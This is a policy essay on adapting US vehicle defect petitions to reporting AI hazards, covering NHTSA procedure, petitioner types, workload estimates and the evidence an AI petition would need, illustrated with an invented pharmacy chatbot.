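# Public defect petitions as a model for reporting AI hazards

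## What a defect petition is and why it might suit AI

A defect petition is a formal request that a regulator investigate a suspected safety defect in a product. In the United States, anyone may file one about a motor vehicle with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, under a right Congress created in 1974. NHTSA must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial. People who worry about harmful behaviour in artificial intelligence (AI) have lately run into the problem that the petition addresses for cars, which is that someone outside the company who notices a danger cannot make an authority decide whether to investigate it.

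The defect petition is part of the US system of car regulation, in which no federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which set minimum requirements for parts such as brakes, tyres, lights and seat belts. A car can meet every standard and still have an accelerator that sticks. The law deals with such defects through recalls. A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners, then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price.

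NHTSA's booklet for vehicle owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, describes a safety defect as a problem that creates an unreasonable safety risk and that a whole group of similarly designed or similarly built vehicles may share. This includes steering parts that break suddenly, but not rust on a body panel, poor paint or a broken radio. A problem can fit this description even if no one has been hurt and no one knows the cause.

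Most recalls start when a manufacturer discovers a defect itself. But manufacturers miss defects, and some hide them, as General Motors did with a faulty ignition switch. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) looks for these defects, and a petition is one way for the public to ask it to investigate a suspected defect.

### The petition, from filing to decision

Section 30162 of title 49 of the U.S. Code gives any interested person the right to file a petition. The petition must state facts that the person claims make a recall order necessary, and must briefly describe the order. NHTSA's regulation, 49 CFR Part 552, also requires the petitioner to write in English, give a name and address, and put the word "Petition" in the heading. Without that word, the agency treats the document as ordinary correspondence and considers any suggestions in it only at its discretion. A petition sent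 to the wrong address still counts from the moment staff identify it.

Staff then conduct a technical review. They may use only the petitioner's material and information the agency already has, or they may collect more. They may also hold a public meeting, where people can present evidence but cannot cross-examine witnesses.

The head of the agency then grants or denies the petition. Under the regulation, the head may consider the agency's resources, its other priorities and its chances of winning if the eventual order ended up in court, as well as the petition's technical merits. A denial therefore does not necessarily mean that NHTSA thinks the vehicle is safe. The agency is supposed to tell the petitioner the outcome within 120 days of receiving the petition, but Claims Journal (2014) reported that NHTSA has said it often needs longer.

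If the agency grants the petition, ODI must promptly open an investigation to determine whether a defect exists, but the grant itself is not a finding that one does. If the agency denies the petition, it has another 45 days to publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A petitioner whose petition is denied on the last permitted day could therefore wait a total of 165 days for those reasons.

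In 1985, for example, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA to investigate automatic transmissions that Ford had built between 1966 and 1979, which allegedly slipped out of "Park" and let cars roll away without warning. NHTSA had already investigated similar allegations and reached a settlement in which Ford agreed to notify owners of a possible defect. The agency had kept the right to reopen the matter if new facts appeared, and the Center said it had some. Officials reviewed the petition, new information from Ford and other carmakers, and the agency's own accident reports. In July the head of the agency denied the petition, unconvinced that further work was likely to lead to a defect finding.

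Congress's report on the final text, preserved in the White House's file on the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), describes the new right under the heading "Agency Responsibility" but does not explain why Congress wanted a deadline. A natural guess is that petitions had been going unanswered. An earlier draft would have let a dissatisfied petitioner sue, and a court could have ordered the government to start or finish the proceeding if it found that the vehicle posed an unreasonable risk. *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1987), the first of two D.C. Circuit rulings in the lawsuit over the Ford petition, says that a House committee removed that clause. The court reheard the case and decided it again in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988). The statute as passed requires the government to answer a petition and explain any refusal, but does not require it to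 grant the petition.

### Complaints, petitions and compulsory reports

ODI also learns of defects from complaints and from manufacturers' mandatory self-reports. The three channels differ mainly in what they require the regulator to do.

Anyone can complain to NHTSA online or by telephone, even about a vehicle they don't own. Staff read the complaint and enter it in a public database without the personal details. NHTSA doesn't guarantee any further action, and it warns owners that it gets too many reports to return every call and that no set number of reports will trigger an investigation.

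Complaints gain force as they accumulate. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) includes a sample of the grid investigators use to rank a suspected problem by how badly it could injure someone, whether a typical driver would notice some warning, and how often it has happened. At the lowest of the five frequency levels, no fault is in the red zone, however deadly. A fault that could kill without warning enters the red zone at the second level, and an equally severe fault with a reasonable warning enters it only at the fourth. The grid is a sensible way to ration investigators' time, but a person with good evidence of a grave but rare problem may have to wait for it to happen to other people.

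Manufacturers' reports work differently because the duty to report falls on the company. Manufacturers send NHTSA quarterly "early warning" data, which ODI's statisticians search for outliers. Depending on the manufacturer's type and size, the data may cover production, claims of death or injury, reports from the field, customer complaints, warranty claims and property damage. A manufacturer must also file a defect report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, that a safety defect existed. NHTSA then has to check that the report is complete and oversee the recall, but it does not have to decide whether there is a defect, because the company has already conceded that. The weakness of this system is that a company may not report a defect it has not recognised or would rather not recognise.

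Only a petition forces the regulator itself to make a decision. One person with a well-documented case can file one without waiting for a trend in complaints or an admission from the manufacturer. If the regulator refuses the petition, it publishes its reasons, which others can check and dispute.

### How an ODI investigation proceeds

Once a petition is granted, ODI follows the same process as for a problem it has found itself. This normally begins with a preliminary evaluation, which ODI aims to complete within 120 days (separate from the time limit for the petition). The investigator publishes a statement of the issue and asks the manufacturer for information, typically on complaints, crashes, injuries, warranty claims, design changes and parts sales. The manufacturer can also argue its side.

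ODI may close the case at this point because the evidence does not support a defect or because the manufacturer has decided on a recall. If it needs more information, it begins an engineering analysis, which it aims to finish within a year. Investigators can then question the manufacturer further, ask other manufacturers for comparable information, and commission inspections, surveys and tests, some of them at NHTSA's research centre.

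If ODI concludes that there is a defect and the manufacturer does nothing, a panel of experts from across the agency reviews the evidence. ODI sends a letter requesting a recall if the panel agrees. If the manufacturer still doesn't act, NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order the recall. The manufacturer can challenge the order in federal court, where the agency has the burden of proof. Few disputes go that far, because manufacturers usually announce a recall before NHTSA makes a formal decision.

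ODI can also investigate a recall, by opening a recall query, if the manufacturer seems to have recalled too few vehicles or the repair seems not to work. Members of the public have a separate right to petition for a hearing on whether a manufacturer has reasonably met its duties to notify owners and fix the defect.

### Flaws, hazards, incidents and behavioural defects

Vehicle safety relies mainly on one term, "defect". Writers on AI use several terms, sometimes inconsistently, and a petition process would have to choose among them.

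The broadest term is *flaw*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. For example, if a pharmacy's chatbot has instructions not to discuss controlled drugs, but customers can get round them by claiming to be nurses, the chatbot has a flaw, whether or not anyone ever exploits it to do harm.

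A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm, even if it hasn't yet. To identify one, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that has tried to standardise these terms, asks whether an incident could plausibly follow. If the pharmacy let its chatbot approve repeat prescriptions with no pharmacist checking them, that would be a hazard from the first day. Security specialists tend to say "vulnerability" instead, and Longpre and colleagues define the two words identically.

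An *incident* is an event in which an AI system has caused or contributed to harm. The OECD counts injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with the real example of a woman deceived by a fraud that used the actor Brad Pitt's name. Some writers also count near misses, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) does, though it notes that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025. The narrower definition is safer for a petition process, because a petition about a hazard is meant to get a decision before an incident occurs.

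None of these terms quite corresponds to a safety defect in a car. The nearest equivalent would be a *behavioural defect*, a recurring tendency of an AI system to act in a way that creates an unreasonable risk, whether or not its cause is known. The pharmacy's chatbot would have one if it repeatedly quoted adult doses to parents asking about small children. The word "recurring" excludes a single odd answer, and serves the same purpose as the group of similar vehicles in the recall law. The definition also separates the product's failings from its users' crimes. A fraudster's deepfake is an incident, but the image generator may have done exactly what its user asked, and it is harder to decide whether it should have refused than whether a brake should work.

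### The case for borrowing the procedure, and the doubts

AI systems resemble cars in the ways that made petitions useful. American developers, the companies that train AI models and can change them, don't need government approval before release, so many problems come to light only in use. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their systems, particularly when customers use them in ways nobody considered during development. Outside researchers and ordinary users are independent and have knowledge the developer lacks. One model may also serve millions of people, so a dangerous tendency that a single user documents may well be present for all of them, much as a badly designed part is present in every car of the same type.

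Developers also have reasons to play down what they learn. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when rival models could plausibly have the same weakness. They suggest that competition is partly why. A developer may take a report seriously and fix the problem quietly, but the person who sent it usually cannot tell. A petition would at least give that person a reasoned answer from someone other than the developer.

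One serious doubt, however, is that AI behaviour varies from run to run. A chatbot may give a dangerous answer once and a harmless one when someone repeats the same question. When ODI groups vehicle incidents, it looks for a common fault, meaning the same or a similar part failing in a similar way under similar conditions. A language model has no obvious part to point at, and a developer who cannot reproduce a failure may call it a fluke. But an intermittent behaviour can still be a defect. The recall law has never required a defect to show itself every time, and Ford's transmissions were not alleged to slip on every journey. Variation does make it harder to establish how often a behaviour occurs, so a petitioner would probably need many trials where a car owner might need a few photographs.

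Models also change quickly. A car built in 1979 was still much the same machine when the Center for Auto Safety petitioned about it in 1985, but an AI developer may replace a model before a 120-day review is over. The model's name may not even be enough to identify the system the petitioner means. Longpre and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude models come in different families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems they surveyed ask only for the model's name or leave other details to free text. A regulator could easily require more precise details, but it would be harder to decide what to do with a petition when the developer has withdrawn the version in question and says that its successor behaves better.

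The most serious doubt is whether a regulator would have the power to investigate AI petitions. When Congress created the defect petition, it also authorised the Department of Transportation, to which NHTSA belongs, to hold hearings, issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect factories, and impound a vehicle involved in an accident for up to 72 hours. The department feared that other parts of the bill would help manufacturers resist recall orders in court, but it recommended approval, partly for the sake of "our new comprehensive information-gathering authority", according to its memorandum in the White House file. Congress has given no agency a comparable set of powers over AI developers. Without them, a regulator ruling on AI petitions could examine only what the petitioner sent and what the developer chose to add. It could still meet a deadline, but it would presumably deny many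 petitions because only the developer had the evidence needed to support them.

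## Who may file, and how many petitions a regulator can handle

Even a regulator with all the powers it needed over AI developers would need staff to read the public's petitions. The number of petitions would depend partly on who had the right to file. For vehicles, Congress gave that right to "any interested person", which in practice excludes almost nobody. A petitioner doesn't have to own the vehicle or have been harmed by it.

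In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, the company's driverless taxis, break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner's evidence was three links to video footage. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the one-page form that opened the file, lists no crashes or injuries and gives the fleet size as about 1,000 cars. Lambert (2026) estimates in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition. Because the alleged fault is in how the software drives rather than in a broken part, this is about as close as the vehicle system comes to a petition about a behavioural defect in AI. If only owners or crash victims could file, the petitioner might not have had standing.

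### The people who petition about cars

Some petitioners are owners who have had a bad experience. Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, says he could not get out of his car in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that he asked NHTSA to investigate the emergency door release in certain Model 3s, which he considered hidden, unlabelled and hard to find in an emergency. NHTSA estimated that his petition covered 179,701 cars. It denied the petition, giving its reasons in a notice, and closed the file in July 2026.

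Consumer groups file too, as the Center for Auto Safety did over Ford's transmissions. They need not be large or long established. In a petition dated August 2026, David Lazarus wrote for a group called IntoxaLockedOut about a breathalyser that a driver must blow into before the car will start, and again at intervals while driving. According to NHTSA's investigations file, Lazarus alleged that mouthpieces come off during the tests on the road and distract the driver, and that the device can drain a parked car's battery and strand people in extreme heat or cold.

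Crash experts, some of whom work for lawyers, also file petitions. Byron Bloch, a safety consultant who has testified in many lawsuits over crashes, petitioned with Tom Murray in October 2021 about runaway throttles in Kias and Hyundais. The petition covered 52 models or model years, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Declines Probe Into Runaway Throttle Claims* (2026), and NHTSA denied it in June 2026. Experts like Bloch see far more wrecks than any owner does, and lawsuits can give them access to company documents. They may also have clients who want the regulator to agree with them.

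Safety organizations tend to send longer documents and to petition again after a denial. The Institute for Safer Trucking's *Petition to investigate a safety defect* (2024) concerns semi-trailers without side guards, the barriers that stop a car from sliding underneath in a collision. It covers an estimated 2.45 million trailers and draws on crash statistics, crash tests and manufacturers' patents. NHTSA had already denied a 2021 petition on the same subject. The Institute argued that more evidence had accumulated since then, and that an official audit of ODI gave reason to doubt how carefully the agency had weighed the earlier petition.

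Most of these petitioners have obvious counterparts in AI: users, advocacy groups, independent researchers who test models, and professional bodies such as an association of pharmacists. The comparison fails on ownership, because a chatbot can harm people who have never used it, for instance by helping someone else harass them or by giving their doctor bad advice. A rule that only customers may petition would exclude some of the people with the most reason to file.

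### Thousands of complaints, a handful of petitions

The audit that the Institute cited is also the best source on ODI's workload. In *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, the Department of Transportation's inspector general (2023) reported that NHTSA received 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019. Of these, 32,482 needed further substantive review, or about 130 every working day. NHTSA also oversaw 966 recalls that year. ODI opened only 88 investigations of all kinds, in part because manufacturers often announced a recall after talking with its staff, before an investigation began.

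Petitions are much rarer. NHTSA numbers its petition files in sequence each year, and on 19 November 2026 it opened DP26014, the fourteenth with a 2026 number. The highest known number for 2025 is DP25002, which NHTSA opened on 23 December. Judging by these numbers alone, petitions increased sevenfold in a year.

The increase is smaller if petitions are counted by the date they arrived. TruckCodex's *Investigation DP26002*, a copy of an NHTSA record, shows that a petition about wheel fasteners on heavy vehicles reached ODI in November 2025 but got a 2026 number. A petition about the brakes of a Ford hybrid arrived on December 22, 2025, and became DP26004. Counting both toward 2025 gives at least four petitions for that year and at most twelve for 2026 so far.

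The numbers also depend on when ODI opens each file. It opened DP26005 on 13 July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), and nine more over the next four months or so. One of the nine was for a petition about Ford engines that had arrived on 13 June. ODI opened that file on 23 October, 132 days later, after the 120-day deadline for deciding the petition had passed. Some of the autumn's activity may therefore reflect staff clearing a backlog rather than a sudden rise in petitions. 2025 may also have been a quiet year. Bloch and Murray's petition was DP21-003, as Govly (2026) records, so there were at least three files for 2021. Petitions probably did increase in 2026, but there are too few to tell why.

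There is no direct evidence for the explanation that people now use chatbots to write petitions, although a chatbot can produce the required headings and legal citations in minutes, without the petitioner having to read 49 CFR Part 552. NHTSA's descriptions of the five latest petitions contain no sign of chatbot use, and the regulation does not require petitioners to say how they wrote their text. A petition's style is little evidence either way. In TruckCodex's *Investigation DP26003*, a petitioner complains that a smell of petrol from a 2006 Nissan indicates "a breach in fuel system integrity", a phrase that could have come from a chatbot, a mechanic or someone familiar with recall notices. Heavy correspondence is not new either. ODI told the inspector general that an "unprecedented increase in correspondence" was one reason for its delays, and the cases the auditors sampled all began before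 the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

AI-written filings would probably be common in a process for AI hazards, since many petitioners would regularly use the systems they were complaining about. AI authorship is no reason to reject a petition, because a researcher with good evidence and poor English would benefit from the help. But an official may need weeks to answer a petition that took ten minutes to write.

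### What 50 or 500 AI petitions would take

ODI's record is a starting point for estimating the work. From 2018 to 2021, according to the inspector general, it opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations and 4 engineering analyses a year. By 2021 it had 88 full-time staff in its five vehicle defect divisions and two supporting divisions, which handle recalls and trends. The staff also did much other work, so dividing 88 by 21 would greatly overstate how many people each investigation needs.

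Suppose instead that an investigation takes one person a year, or one staff-year. ODI's 21 investigations would then have occupied about a quarter of its staff, which seems plausible for an office with so many complaints to screen and recalls to oversee. Suppose also that a full technical review takes one person 55 working days (a quarter of a working year), that a brief review of a weak or repetitive petition takes 11, and that the regulator grants one petition in ten. These figures are guesses, and anyone with better ones can substitute them. The table gives the results in staff-years.

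| Work | 50 petitions a year | 500 petitions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, if all are brief | 2.5 | 25 |
| Reviews, if all are full | 12.5 | 125 |
| Investigations that follow | 5 | 50 |
| Total with brief reviews | 7.5 | 75 |
| Total with full reviews | 17.5 | 175 |

A unit one-fifth the size of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) could fully review 50 petitions a year, more than three times as many as NHTSA has numbered for 2026. Fully reviewing 500 a year would take twice ODI's staff. Even with only brief reviews, 500 petitions would take 75 people, most of them to investigate the 50 petitions that were granted. Those 50 investigations would be more than twice as many as ODI was opening each year for the whole American vehicle fleet. If the regulator granted one petition in four instead of one in ten, it would have 125 to investigate.

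The deadline also puts pressure on the regulator. If 500 petitions arrived evenly through the year and each took the full 120 days, about 164 would be open at any one time. With 50 petitions, about 16 would be open.

Hiring would help less than the table implies. ODI's staff grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of investigations it opened fell slightly from the 2015 to 2017 average of 18 preliminary evaluations and 5 engineering analyses a year. The new employees may have done other valuable work, and many defects led to recalls without an investigation. But the inspector general also heard about delays that had little to do with the number of investigators. Cases waited for managers to approve them and for manufacturers to reply, and some denials were late because ODI's leaders wanted more time to word them tactfully.

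An AI regulator could avoid some of this by keeping its denials plain and short. It could also combine petitions about the same behaviour in the same model, review the evidence together and send everyone a single decision. Current language models could do much of the sorting, since they can easily group near-identical petitions, but an official would still have to check that no petition in a group described something new. The regulator's workload would then depend on the number of distinct hazards raised rather than the number of people who raised them. Without these measures, a campaign that persuaded a few hundred people to send in the same text could occupy the regulator for months.

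### Petitioners with something to gain

Another worry about open filing, besides volume, is that some petitioners stand to make money if the product's reputation suffers. NHTSA has dealt with at least one apparent case.

In September 2019 Brian Sparks, of Berkeley, California, petitioned NHTSA to recall every Tesla Model S, Model X and Model 3 built since 2013. He alleged sudden unintended acceleration, in which a car surges forward without the driver pressing the accelerator. In *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to Recall All Tesla Vehicles*, he relied on complaints that drivers had made to NHTSA, and argued that Tesla had data showing what had happened in the crashes but refused to share it with the owners. Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims*, citing the Associated Press, describes Sparks as an investor with a short position in Tesla's stock, which is a bet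 that the price will fall. Tesla called the petition "completely false" in a blog post and said it came from a short seller, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Criticizes Acceleration Petition Filed to NHTSA*.

According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), the agency did not accept Sparks's September letter as a valid petition because he had left out his name and address. He supplied them in December, and ODI opened the file, DP20-001, in January 2020. Over the following year he kept adding complaints until he had identified 232 separate incidents, including 203 reported crashes. ODI asked Tesla for records on 207 complaints, including some that ODI had found itself, and obtained crash data for 118 of the 217 crashes it looked at.

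The data suggested driver error. In 97 per cent of the unintended-acceleration crashes for which ODI had data, the driver had pushed the accelerator at least 85 per cent of the way down. In nine out of ten, nobody had touched the brake. Sparks had emphasized the case of a Model S that left a driveway with no one inside, since no driver could have hit the wrong pedal. The car's log showed that its motors had been off, and ODI concluded that it had slid down a slope covered in fresh snow. NHTSA denied the petition and published its denial in January 2021.

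NHTSA does not discuss Sparks's investments in its account of the petition's history and the crash analysis. It tested his claims against Tesla's records, as it might have done for an owner or a consumer group, and it was surely right to do so. He appears to have been wrong about the cars, but Tesla did hold the evidence that would settle the matter, as he had said. The review also gave the public an explanation for crashes that had worried many people, and it published reasons that others could use. Costas Lakafossis later petitioned for a recall of all Teslas built since 2013 on a different theory, that their controls make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA denied that petition too.

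Barring short sellers would not have achieved much anyway, because Sparks could have given his spreadsheet to an aggrieved owner to file. Disclosure is a better protection. An AI regulator could require petitioners to declare any investments, lawsuits or payments connected with the developer, and publish the declaration beside the petition. Officials could then examine selective evidence more closely without ignoring sound evidence.

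Disclosure would not stop a short seller from getting publicity, which may be all the short seller wants. A petition can damage a company as soon as the regulator opens a file, before anyone has tested the claims. When NHTSA began reviewing Clouse's petition, Fortune reported that regulators had "opened a probe", although the same article explained that the agency had not decided whether to grant the petition. NHTSA makes this confusion more likely by listing petitions in the same file as its investigations. An AI regulator could keep a separate list of undecided petitions and include the developer's reply next to each.

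Competitors may be the most useful petitioners in AI, because a rival developer has the staff and computing power to run thousands of tests on another company's model. They would also be the most awkward, because a rival has an obvious motive to report only the embarrassing results. Still, as Longpre and colleagues pointed out, rival models may well have the same weakness, so a developer that petitioned against a competitor would risk drawing attention to its own product.

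Litigants face a risk too. A grant could help them in settlement talks, but a published denial gives the defendant an official document to show the jury. Neither risk would deter everyone, but each gives petitioners a reason not to file baseless petitions.

### Open filing or approved bodies

A regulator could avoid much of this trouble by accepting petitions only from organisations it trusts. Britain does something similar with "super-complaints". Under section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002, a consumer body designated by the government can complain that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. Designated bodies include the consumer association Which? and the charity Citizens Advice. The Competition and Markets Authority then has 90 days to publish a response saying whether it will act and why. It can decline to act, as a regulator can with a defect petition.

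Designated bodies have used the power about once a year at most, and several complaints have had large effects. In 2005 Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. The competition authorities investigated and eventually banned lenders from selling it at the same time as the loan. In 2011 Which? complained about the fees companies charged for paying by card, and the government later banned excessive fees. But designation does not guarantee success. In 2009 the Campaign for Real Ale complained about contracts that oblige pubs to buy their beer from the company that owns the building, and the regulator decided to take no action.

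Having few complainants does not ensure a quick answer either, if the law sets no deadline. A separate British scheme lets designated bodies complain about policing. Two campaigning organisations, Liberty and Southall Black Sisters, used it in December 2018 to challenge how police shared victims' details with immigration officials, and waited two years for the findings.

The closest British scheme to an AI hazard petition is in the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets eligible organisations complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about online services. They can complain about a material risk of significant harm as well as harm that has already occurred, which would suit hazards. But Ofcom can consider a complaint about a single service only if it is particularly important or affects a large number of people. That restriction would suit AI poorly, because a dangerous behaviour may well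 occur in only one developer's model. For the most capable models, the EU has an even narrower channel, which consists of alerts from an official panel of scientists.

Allowing only approved bodies to file would reduce the number of petitions and probably raise their standard. Citizens Advice, for example, hears from enormous numbers of people and can identify a pattern before it complains. It also has a reputation to protect, so it is unlikely to file a complaint supported only by three videos. But the restriction would disadvantage people who have good evidence and no organisation behind them. A lone researcher who discovered that a model gave dangerous instructions in an obscure language would first have to persuade a charity to take up the case. The charity might have no one who could check the finding, or might be busy with problems that affected more of its members, and it would not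 have to give the researcher a decision or reasons.

An AI company employee who wants to stay anonymous could hardly file a petition personally, because published denials normally identify the petitioner. NHTSA, for example, named Christopher Mammarella in a notice about Acuras. An approved body could file in its own name instead, provided the documents did not reveal the source. Open filing allows this too, because a lawyer or a campaign group can be the petitioner. It could also let people give their names to the regulator in confidence. A wholly anonymous report could still count as a complaint, and officials could use its contents. NHTSA did much the same with Sparks's first letter, whose contents it later included in its analysis.

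Open filing seems the better choice for AI while petitions number in the dozens, because the regulator could answer them all and would hear from people whom no approved body represents. If petitions reached the hundreds, the regulator could give established organisations a faster route and answer repetitive petitions with a brief joint decision. Barring individuals altogether would be unwise. The petition about Tesla's Robotaxis rests on three videos, and nobody can be sure whether that is too little evidence or an early warning until NHTSA has looked into it.

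## What a petition must show

NHTSA sets no minimum standard of evidence for filing a petition, so three links to video footage were enough to make the Robotaxi document a valid one. A petition must be in English, carry the required heading, and give the petitioner's name and address. Beyond these formalities, it only has to state the alleged facts and the order sought.

If any of this is missing, the 120-day deadline doesn't start, and NHTSA doesn't have to give the writer a decision. Brian Sparks lost about three months this way with his first letter about Teslas. Sending a petition to the wrong address doesn't invalidate it. The regulation still gives an address on Seventh Street in Washington, while recent notices give one on New Jersey Avenue.

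An AI regulator could sensibly keep the formal threshold about this low. A pharmacist who notices a chatbot quoting the wrong doses shouldn't need a lawyer to trigger the regulator's deadline for a response. But staff should tell a petitioner within a few days if something is missing, so that a paperwork error doesn't delay the petition by months.

### What investigators look for

A petition that meets the formal requirements gets a technical review, and many fail there. ODI's staff look for similar failures across many vehicles, crashes or injuries, and a plausible mechanism by which the vehicle's design or manufacture causes the failure.

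A petition about oil pans on Hyundais and Kias fell short on all three points. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP22-003* (2024), a consulting firm and four trade associations filed it in July 2022. They alleged that the drain plug at the bottom of the oil pan could work loose on the road, which would let the oil pour out and could make the engine seize, often at highway speed. One of the four was the Automotive Oil Change Association, whose members presumably had an interest in blaming the pan rather than the last oil change.

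Over the next year the petitioners sent four more letters and brought their total to 166 complaints, but by then the petition covered an estimated 11.5 million vehicles. These spanned at least 144 combinations of model and model year, so there was barely more than one complaint for each combination. Even if every complaint was sound, the rate was about 1.4 per 100,000 vehicles.

The petitioners had taken eight complaints from NHTSA's database, but ODI found that three of them concerned other problems, such as engines that used too much oil. ODI then searched the database and found 46 more relevant complaints. None of these 51 complaints reported a crash or a fire, and every model had fewer than two complaints per 100,000 vehicles. The Hyundai Sonata had the most complaints, with 15 in total. A petition about only the Sonata would have been easier to assess, but probably no more successful.

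The main dispute was over what caused the failures. The petitioners argued that paint disguised the gasket, the ring that seals the plug, and could stick it to the pan, so a mechanic might easily leave the old gasket in place and put a new one on top. They also called the pan flimsy and supplied photographs of five cracked pans. ODI replied that no plug had come out before a car's first oil change, that all the cracks were right beside the plug, and that several photographs showed marks probably left by a tool. It attributed the failures to bad servicing.

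ODI supported this with two older cases. Honda CR-Vs from 2003 to 2005 had engine fires at a rate of more than 30 per 100,000 after mechanics doubled up the gaskets on oil filters, and ODI closed its investigation without a recall. But in 2013, a company recalled oil filters it had made with faulty threads. So a high failure rate may not be enough if investigators blame someone other than the manufacturer.

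ODI's figures are hard to dispute, but its reasoning about blame is weaker, because a design that leads many competent mechanics into the same mistake is arguably part of the cause. In October 2023, Hyundai published instructions that stressed removing the old gasket, which was close to something the petitioners had asked for. Whatever its reasons, Hyundai seems to have seen some value in the warning.

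Another petition, from August 2022, cited 1,803 deaths between 1994 and 2015 in crashes where a car ran under the back of a box-shaped semi-trailer. It asked NHTSA to investigate trailers without effective rear guards. But according to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP22-004* (2024), the petitioners named no manufacturer. They later sent in more than 200 news articles, over a third of which either covered the same crash as another article or did not describe a crash at all. After much research of its own, ODI established that 22 of the events involved box trailers. It could identify the manufacturer in nine of those events, but could not identify the model year in any.

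NHTSA denied the petition mainly because it had tightened its standard for rear guards about a month before the petition arrived, and thought general rules were a better way to deal with the problem. It had also put one of the petitioners, Marianne Karth, on an advisory committee on the subject. But with those gaps, the articles would have been a poor basis for an investigation anyway, since a recall has to identify the vehicles it covers.

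### What an AI petition would contain

A petition against "chatbots that encourage self-harm" based on 200 newspaper stories would give an investigator nothing to test. The stories might name the product, but few would include which version the person had used or what came earlier in the conversation. Such a petition may still be a good argument for a general rule.

Arguments like the one over the oil pans would probably be common too. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot described earlier keeps quoting adult doses to parents of small children. The pharmacy may blame the model, the developer may blame the pharmacy's instructions, and both may say the parents should have asked more clearly. A petitioner can't see those instructions and shouldn't have to settle the argument, but it would help to show that ordinary questions from parents produce the error.

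The table shows what a useful petition about this chatbot might contain. The details are invented.

| What the petition gives | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The pharmacy's "Ask Us" chatbot. The site names the underlying model but not the version, so the petitioner gives the date and time of every test |
| Access route | The pharmacy's public website, from Ohio, without logging in |
| Settings | A new conversation each time, with no memory of earlier ones and no uploaded files |
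| Trials and failures | 200 conversations from a script, of which 9 contained a dangerous dose |
| Full transcripts | All 200, including the 191 harmless ones |
| Case for harm | Parents of children under six would act on the answer, and few would recognise an adult dose |
| Order requested | That the company responsible correct the behaviour and warn people who have used the chatbot |

The settings matter because the same model can behave differently when it has more time to reason, access to earlier conversations or web search. People who use a model through a developer's programming interface can often choose these settings, and they bypass any instructions and filters a company has added to its own product. A failure found that way may not occur on the pharmacy's website, and vice versa.

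Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for FLARE-AI and found that they rarely collect these details in a usable way. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers. The developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, version, access route and user's location, which can determine which law applies.

OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while one run by the non-profit research organisation MITRE has 53. A longer form isn't necessarily better. People who send reports told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to act on. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires six answers and offers up to 30 questions, some of which appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. That would suit petitions well, provided the required answers included the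 version or, where the user can't see it, the time of the test.

Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. A petition modelled on NHTSA's would not allow it either, so in that respect it would be no worse than most of them. A regulator that kept petitioners' names confidential would be more welcoming than the nine systems that don't allow anonymous reports.

A petition about flaws in what a model writes must show how often they occur, as well as give examples. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a March 2025 paper by 34 authors that recommends a standard report, with figures for how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts. An AI petitioner can measure this rate by repeating the test, whereas the car petitioners had to estimate theirs from whatever drivers happened to report.

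### Nine dangerous replies in 200

The invented petitioner found 9 dangerous replies in 200 conversations, a rate of 4.5%. Another 200 conversations would probably give a somewhat different number, so the petition should also state a range. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval, which statisticians use for proportions because it behaves well when failures are few. If p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval is

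(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 9 failures in 200, this gives 5.4% plus or minus 3.0 percentage points, or about 2.4% to 8.3%. Even at the lower figure, roughly one conversation in 42 would contain a dangerous dose. That is surely enough to justify a closer look at a product that advises parents about medicine.

It also shows why an official can't dismiss the petition after trying the chatbot a few times. If the true rate is 4.5%, ten attempts have a 63% chance of producing no dangerous reply, and 50 attempts still have about a 10% chance. A developer that reports being "unable to reproduce" the problem should have to say how many times it tried.

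However, the interval accounts only for chance and can't correct for a badly designed test. Suppose the 200 conversations consisted of 20 questions asked ten times each, and all nine dangerous replies came from one question. The chatbot would then have failed nine times out of ten on that question and never on the other 19. The overall rate of 4.5% would describe both results poorly, and the Wilson interval would no longer be valid because it treats the 200 conversations as independent.

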